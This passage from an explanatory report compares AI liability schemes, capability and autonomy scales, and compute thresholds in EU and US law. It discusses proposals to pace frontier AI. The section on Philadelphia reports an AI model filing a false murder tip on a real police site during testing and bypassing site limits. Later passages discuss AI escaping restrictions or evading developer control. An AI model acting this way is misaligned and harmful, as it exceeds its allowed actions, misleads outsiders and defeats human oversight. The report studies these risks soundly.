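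### Five levels of liability

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the think tank interface, proposes to close these gaps by tying liability to levels of autonomy. It starts from British law on self-driving vehicles, which moves responsibility away from the person in the driving seat once the vehicle drives itself. The brief's five levels depend on how broad the agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can use outside tools. Feng and colleagues' five levels depend only on the user's role.

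The user would remain largely liable at Levels 1 and 2, because the agent does narrow tasks under supervision. The developers would bear most of the liability at Level 5. The brief is inconsistent about Level 3. Its summary says that responsibility begins to shift at that level, but the main text groups Level 3 with the agents whose users are clearly in charge.

Different companies may have built an agent's model, the software around it and its interface. Soder and colleagues would often hold them jointly responsible, so that a victim would not have to work out which company made the mistake. They also suggest that insurers could compensate victims first and recover the money from whoever was at fault. Strict liability might suit Level 5 and perhaps some Level 4 agents, since these can cause harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

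Soder and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents differ from self-driving cars. A British regulator has to authorise a self-driving vehicle before it goes on the road, so its user can assume that someone has checked it. Nobody does this for AI agents. If users' liability disappeared along with their control, they might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, expecting someone else to pay. They therefore want users to remain responsible for choosing an agent sensibly and overseeing it as far as they can.

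### Three tiers based on social role

Ning and Ding base legal duties on what kind of entity a system is. They score each system as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions, and the combination of scores determines its tier. The dimensions are cyber (how independently it processes information), physical (how it acts through a body), social (how far it takes part in human relationships) and thinking (how it sets goals and plans).

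| Tier | Profile | Legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Confined Actors | One or two dimensions at least moderate; social minimal | Stricter product liability and safety certification |
| Socially-Aware Interactors | Three or more dimensions, with social at least moderate | Duties of care for creators and deployers; limited rights for the system |
| CPST-Integrated Agents (named after the four dimensions) | Deep on all four | A limited form of legal personhood |

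A system can change tier without any technical change. For example, a cleaning robot might become an elderly person's main companion, and its maker would then owe that person more. Ning and Ding propose reassessing systems after major updates or long use, such as 12 months. This is an advantage over a label that a manufacturer assigns once.

The scheme is less suited to deciding who pays for an agent's mistakes. An agent that moves millions of euros but never forms a relationship with anyone would be in the lowest tier, alongside a robot arm. The rights in the middle tier, such as protection against arbitrary deactivation, could also make it harder to switch off a system that is causing harm. Limited personhood in the highest tier again raises the problem of shielding people from liability. Ning and Ding compare it to corporate personhood, which they say people have exploited to diffuse accountability.

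### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents and does not determine who is liable in court. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before deployment, assign responsibility to named people, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do and what they have to check.

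The framework does not sort agents into tiers. It recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an agent takes an irreversible action. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, and advises organisations to check that human oversight keeps working. A court could treat this advice as evidence of what a careful company does, even though no company has to follow it.

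### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled out a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Nobody forwarded the tip to the police, who later found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam.

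Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after one of its AI models submitted a bogus tip. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police were angry they had not heard sooner. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the impact of the cases the company had found as minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

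Anthropic was the developer because it trained the model, the deployer because it gave the model access to live websites, and the user because the assignment came from its own testing. The police were outsiders who had never agreed to deal with an AI agent.

| Rule or proposal | What someone applying it would ask | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 resolution | Who trained the system, and how autonomous was it? | Anthropic would be responsible, but the resolution's "smart robots" need at least a minor physical body |
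| AB 316, if Californian law applied | Did the company develop or use the AI, and did it cause harm through negligence? | Anthropic could not blame Claude's autonomy, but the police would still have to prove harm |
| Revised Product Liability Directive, if this had happened in the EU | Did a defect injure an individual or damage their property or data? | No claim |
| *Moffatt* | Did someone rely on careless information from the company's program? | No, because the police never acted on the tip |
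| Soder and colleagues' levels | How much control did the user have? | Probably Level 5, so the developer would be mainly liable |
| Ning and Ding's tiers | How deep was its social role? | Minimal, so product liability would apply |
| Singapore's framework | Did the deployer limit what the agent could submit, and require approval for sensitive forms? | The limits plainly failed to stop the form |

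The level of autonomy makes no practical difference to who is liable in this case, because Anthropic is both the user and the developer. The lack of measurable damage matters much more. Even if a detective had spent a week on the tip, the police might not be able to recover the cost, because American courts often refuse to let public bodies recover the cost of ordinary public services from whoever made them necessary. Singapore's framework is the most useful for preventing a repetition, because it concerns the missing safeguard, regardless of how much harm the tip did.

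The outcomes under these rules would differ more if a different party held each role. Suppose a software firm had deployed the model to test online forms, a customer had started the run, and the tip had named an innocent man who lost $50,000 in wages. Under Californian law he could sue all three parties, and each could blame the others but not the AI. Soder and colleagues would put most of the loss on the developers. Under the European directive he would probably recover nothing unless he had also suffered a medically recognised psychological injury.

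### When an approval button moves the bill

The main attraction of a sliding scale is that it puts responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm. Soder and colleagues also expect it to improve design, because developers who want to avoid Level 5 liability would build in control points, such as user approval for payments. But a developer can add an approval button without ensuring that users read what they approve.

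Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, so the expected annual loss is $10,000. The developer pays 80 per cent of any loss if the agent acts alone, and 20 per cent if the user must approve its actions. The user pays the rest. Approval prevents 5 per cent of the losses if users hardly read the requests, and 90 per cent if they have the time and information to check them properly.

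| Design | Expected loss | Developer pays | User pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | $10,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Approval that users hardly read | $9,500 | $1,900 | $7,600 |
| Approval that users check properly | $1,000 | $200 | $800 |

Adding the nearly useless button saves the developer $6,100 a year but reduces the expected loss by only $500. Making the approval work would prevent another $8,500 in losses, but the developer would save only $1,700 of that. If better warnings and fewer, clearer requests cost the developer $3,000 a year, it would therefore be better off leaving the button as it was.

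A court could correct this by asking whether the user had real control, with enough time, an understanding of the request and a way to stop the action. Data protection authorities already take this approach to Article 22 of the GDPR, and do not count a clerk's approval as human involvement if the clerk did not check the decision. If the developer's share stayed at 80 per cent until users' approval was an effective check, the developer would pay $7,600 with the nearly useless button and would save $7,400 by making the check effective.

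Courts would need evidence for this, such as logs of how long users spent on each request and how often they refused one. Courts could reasonably require the developer to produce that evidence, because the developer designed the approval step and usually has the data. A user who ignored a clear warning should still bear part of the loss.

AB 316 already allows such an inquiry, since juries can compare the fault of everyone involved without first assigning the agent a level. This makes outcomes harder to predict than a fixed scale would, and insurers may dislike it. But a scale makes outcomes predictable only if assessors agree on an agent's level, and nobody has yet shown that they do. Until someone does, autonomy is better used as evidence of who could have prevented the harm than as a formula for dividing damages.

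## Superintelligence as the highest level

Most classification schemes define their highest level by capability, whereas a court dealing with an AI agent's mistake needs to know who could have controlled the agent. Superintelligence, the highest of van Otterlo's classes, is a hypothetical system that outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many researchers expect it to come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have already created duties for developers of the most capable models, but they identify these models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them.

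### Performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people fluent in it. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, which is narrow if it covers a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general if it covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

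| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online services that pass small tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT and Llama 2 in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
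| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Superintelligence |

A general system is rated at a level only if it reaches that level on most tasks, so it can be superhuman at a few tasks and still be at Level 1. The scale measures what a system could do, so keeping a model in the laboratory does not lower its level.

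### Placing three systems

Chess is the easiest case to judge because programs and people can play each other. Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, at Level 4 and the modern engine Stockfish at Level 5. Even these ratings depend on what help the human player may have. An adult with a laptop could run Stockfish, play its moves, and do about as well as the engine. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people being compared may use tools. They suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, but if chess players were also allowed modern aids, Stockfish would no longer qualify for Level 5.

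AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It is at Level 5 because it does this better than the world's top scientists. But hardly anyone makes these predictions without software, so there is no real population of skilled adults to rank it against. Scientists usually find a protein's shape by experiment, and a good experiment can still be more accurate than a prediction. AlphaFold is therefore superhuman at predicting shapes from sequences, but not necessarily at finding them by any method.

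A current frontier model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, is the hardest to place. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023 at Level 1, partly because they were weak at mathematics. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that systems from about 2024 were still at that level. Weakness at mathematics no longer justifies keeping frontier models there, and Level 2 now seems the most defensible placement. The main doubts are that models do less well on tasks that need judgement, as METR found in November, and that a released model usually learns new skills only within a conversation or from stored notes.

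The answer also depends on what "most tasks" means. Suppose a model reaches the 99th percentile on 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks but only the 20th on the rest. If "most" means more than half, the model is a Virtuoso AGI at Level 4. If it means at least 90 tasks, the model is at Level 1. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but below 100 per cent, and do not specify it.

"Levels of AGI" does not always use the comparison group in its own definitions. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because DALL-E 2's pictures are better than most people could draw. But the definition calls for a comparison with people who can draw, and DALL-E 2 often gave hands the wrong number of fingers.

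Another weakness is that generality has only two values. A system that handled a third of all cognitive work would probably be classed as narrow, like a chess engine, despite being far broader. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the levels with a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities an AGI should match, and criticises existing tests for lacking robust comparisons with people. A taxonomy makes it easier to choose the tasks, but someone still has to decide how many of them a general system may fail.

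### Autonomy on its own scale

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, by the role the AI plays.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example | Capability likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Typing in a text editor | None |
| 1 | Tool | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2 | Consultant | Summarising documents on request | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3 | Collaborator | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
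| 4 | Expert | Leading scientific work, with people giving guidance | Expert AGI |
| 5 | Agent | A fully autonomous personal assistant | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

The names are easy to confuse. The consultant is the AI here but the user on Feng and colleagues' scale, and "Expert" is both a level of performance and a level of autonomy.

Morris and colleagues hold that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy without requiring anyone to use them. For example, a driving school might still want a car with no automation long after fully self-driving cars are on sale. Feng and colleagues similarly view autonomy as a design choice, but Morris and colleagues also predict how capable a system must be before each choice is practical.

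Morris and colleagues predicted that Level 5 autonomy would come with Virtuoso AGI. That was too cautious if autonomy only means working without supervision, because developers already leave agents to run unattended and no one has built a Virtuoso AGI. But Morris and colleagues also expect a Level 5 agent to act as people intend and to know when to consult them, so an agent that runs alone and misbehaves has not reached Level 5. The level therefore depends on both how much freedom an agent has and how well it uses that freedom.

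### OpenAI's stages

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff five stages of progress. In order, they are chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a highly educated person, agents that act for a user over several days, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation.

The stages mix capability with autonomy, because only the agents and the organisations have to act for long periods. They also need not arrive in order, since a model that proves a new theorem on request has done an innovator's work without being much of an agent. The stages work better as a company's forecast of what it will build next than as a scale outsiders could use to classify a given system.

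### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results, and adapts human tests of them for AI. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to be an AGI.

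| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The breakdown of GPT-5's score is more informative than the total. The model got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally and doubts that a system that cannot retain new information across sessions could be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding the scores, because a high score for one ability can hide a zero for another. If the scores were multiplied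 instead, GPT-5's total would be zero.

Neither objection affects the definition of AGI, since a system that scores zero in any one area cannot score above 90 per cent overall. But both are reasons against reading 57 per cent as a little over halfway to AGI. The remaining points may be much harder to gain than the earlier ones, or a single advance in memory could add many of them.

The score also cannot detect superintelligence. GPT-5 already has the maximum for mathematics, so a model that solved every open problem in the subject would score no higher. Hendrycks and colleagues set this limit because they wanted to measure human-level ability, not the combined expertise of everyone in the economy.

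Autonomy does not count towards the score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) instead makes autonomy one of the minimum scores for each level. To reach its Level 2, a system must also keep improving itself for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. A system that gave excellent advice but never acted or improved itself could therefore do well on the first scale and fail on the second.

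### Capabilities and forecasts in late 2026

AI's results in mathematics are now well beyond what most skilled adults could achieve. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported. By July, the model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked that the counterexample was very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. These results put AI at Level 5 for some mathematical problems, but they do not establish its level for cognitive work as a whole, because a list of successes leaves out failed attempts.

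Predicted timelines for AGI have shortened. On 25 November, Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind and co-wrote "Levels of AGI", gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This is a lower standard than Competent AGI, which must match skilled adults.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a much higher threshold in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that month. Its authors' estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The two forecasts have similar percentages but concern very different systems, so calling both predictions of AGI would be misleading.

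Recent figures from model training also support this. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers refine the model, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the models' measured capabilities did not accelerate as much.

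Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no one can say how fast AI is improving, because capability has no proper unit. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but one point on a benchmark may be a much larger step at the top of the scale than at the bottom. This argument counts equally against claims of a sevenfold acceleration in capability and claims that progress has stalled. It is weaker against the forecasts above, because predicting that AI will pass a threshold does not depend on equal steps.

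*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) rejects AGI as a guiding goal for research. Its table of competing definitions is good evidence that people who say they are working towards AGI may have different aims. The shared term does little to guide research if one group wants to replace workers and another wants to match an adult's memory.

### Whether superintelligence must be autonomous

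A system that does nothing until someone asks it a question could still be a superintelligence under Morris and colleagues' definition. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter excludes such a system, because it covers only "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Proponents of keeping very capable systems as tools argue that the danger comes from a combination of properties. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) attributes both the power and the risk of AGI to the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. AlphaFold, for example, is extremely capable at one task but cannot pursue plans of its own. A more general system might stay fairly safe if it only answered questions, since a person would decide what to do with each answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a system of this kind, a "Scientist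 AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals.

One reply, from Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is that competition favours agents. If a job has 100 steps, and each step takes the AI one second to work out and a person two minutes to carry out, the job takes about 3 hours and 22 minutes. An agent that carries out the steps instantly finishes in 100 seconds. Making the AI ten times faster would save the person with the tool only 90 seconds, so as AI improves, the person accounts for nearly all the delay. A company that kept its AI as a tool would lose business to one that used an agent.

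Branwen also argued that agents become more capable because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. If so, a developer who gives up autonomy in a system also gives up some capability. A tool is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program can send each answer from a question-answering model to a computer to carry out, then ask the model for the next step.

These replies show that tools are hard to keep as tools, not that superintelligence has to be autonomous. A safety rule could remove much of the competitive pressure if it applied to every company. But some cognitive tasks, such as running a research project for a year, consist largely of acting without instructions. A system that outperformed humans at virtually all cognitive tasks would have to be able to do these. People could forbid it to act autonomously, but it would still have the ability, and could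 use it if they changed their minds or it got around their restrictions.

### Laws for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risks serious enough to affect the whole European market. Their providers must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, such as additions and multiplications. A provider can argue that its model is an exception.

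The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of users, the size of the training data and the model's performance in evaluations. The evaluations cover its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use. Annex XIII therefore treats autonomy as evidence of what a model can do. Autonomy is difficult for the Commission to assess, because developers can run the same model at almost any level of autonomy.

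California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers must publish a report before releasing one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomy as part of the harm. Such a risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model evades its developer's control or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

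New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and applies from January 2027. Amendments agreed with the governor made it similar to California's law, but developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

### Training compute as a stand-in for level

Training compute, the total number of operations used in training, is convenient for lawmakers because they can use it without agreeing on what intelligence is. A developer can also estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it against records of the chips used.

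Its weakness became clearer on 4 December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented data on how Anthropic's models had improved. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan stated that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification that this total includes training after pretraining.

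| Law | Threshold | What counts | A model just under 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | Work meant to improve the model before release, including making synthetic training data | Presumed to have systemic risk |
| SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | The original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Not a frontier model |
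| RAISE Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Much the same as in California | Not a frontier model |

Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore seem to fall outside the American definitions, provided Anthropic counted operations as those laws require. They probably fall within the European one, because a model would have to use less than a tenth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to fall outside it. Some may have done so, since backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less" than 10<sup>26</sup>.

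The counting rules matter most near a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for pretraining, 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning, and another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to make synthetic data with an older model. The total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> with the synthetic data and 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> without it. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so a lawyer could argue that the resulting model is not a frontier model.

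If even one of Anthropic's models passed the threshold, the company would still be a frontier developer under SB 53 and would need a risk framework. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above it. But SB 53 requires a report before release only for frontier models, so Anthropic could legally release a smaller model without one, even if it was more capable than last year's largest model. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway.

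The gap will widen if training keeps getting more efficient. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 may have needed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that methods developed since could cut this to a third. If so, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10<sup>26</sup> operations and stay at or just below the American threshold. backslashN concludes more broadly that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters may fail, because dangerous models could soon come from clusters too small to monitor.

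Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Such limits would account for better algorithms, but Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Radar Digital gives examples from Anthropic's capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may bring its own safety risks.

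Compute is still useful as a first filter, as long as the threshold is low and regulators can add models that fall below it. The EU's rule meets both conditions. The American laws rely more heavily on a single number, which already seems to miss some of the models the laws were meant to cover.

### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the term is now the government's official name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to systems that outperform humans. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up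 the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

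Unlike a compute threshold, the waiting period applies to what a model does. A company could sell the new model to customers while keeping it out of its own research. The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Of these proposals, it comes closest to regulating autonomy at the highest level of capability.

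Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation for its own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a similar concern about Amodei's earlier essay. Karpf agreed that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down.

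The November plan partly addresses Karpf's criticism, because Congress would make the rules and a regulator would enforce them. The conflict of interest remains, since a slowdown could help whichever company is ahead. That is a good reason for legislators to get advice from people who do not work for AI companies, but it does not show that the proposed rules are bad. Requirements for outside testing would also apply to Anthropic.

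A more practical difficulty is deciding when a model is "much stronger" than the last one. If Lewis is right that capability has no proper unit, any number in the statute will be somewhat arbitrary. Congress could instead start the waiting period when AI does a certain share of a company's research without human help. Companies can estimate this share, as OpenAI already does, but a company close to the limit could stay below it by having staff step in a little earlier.
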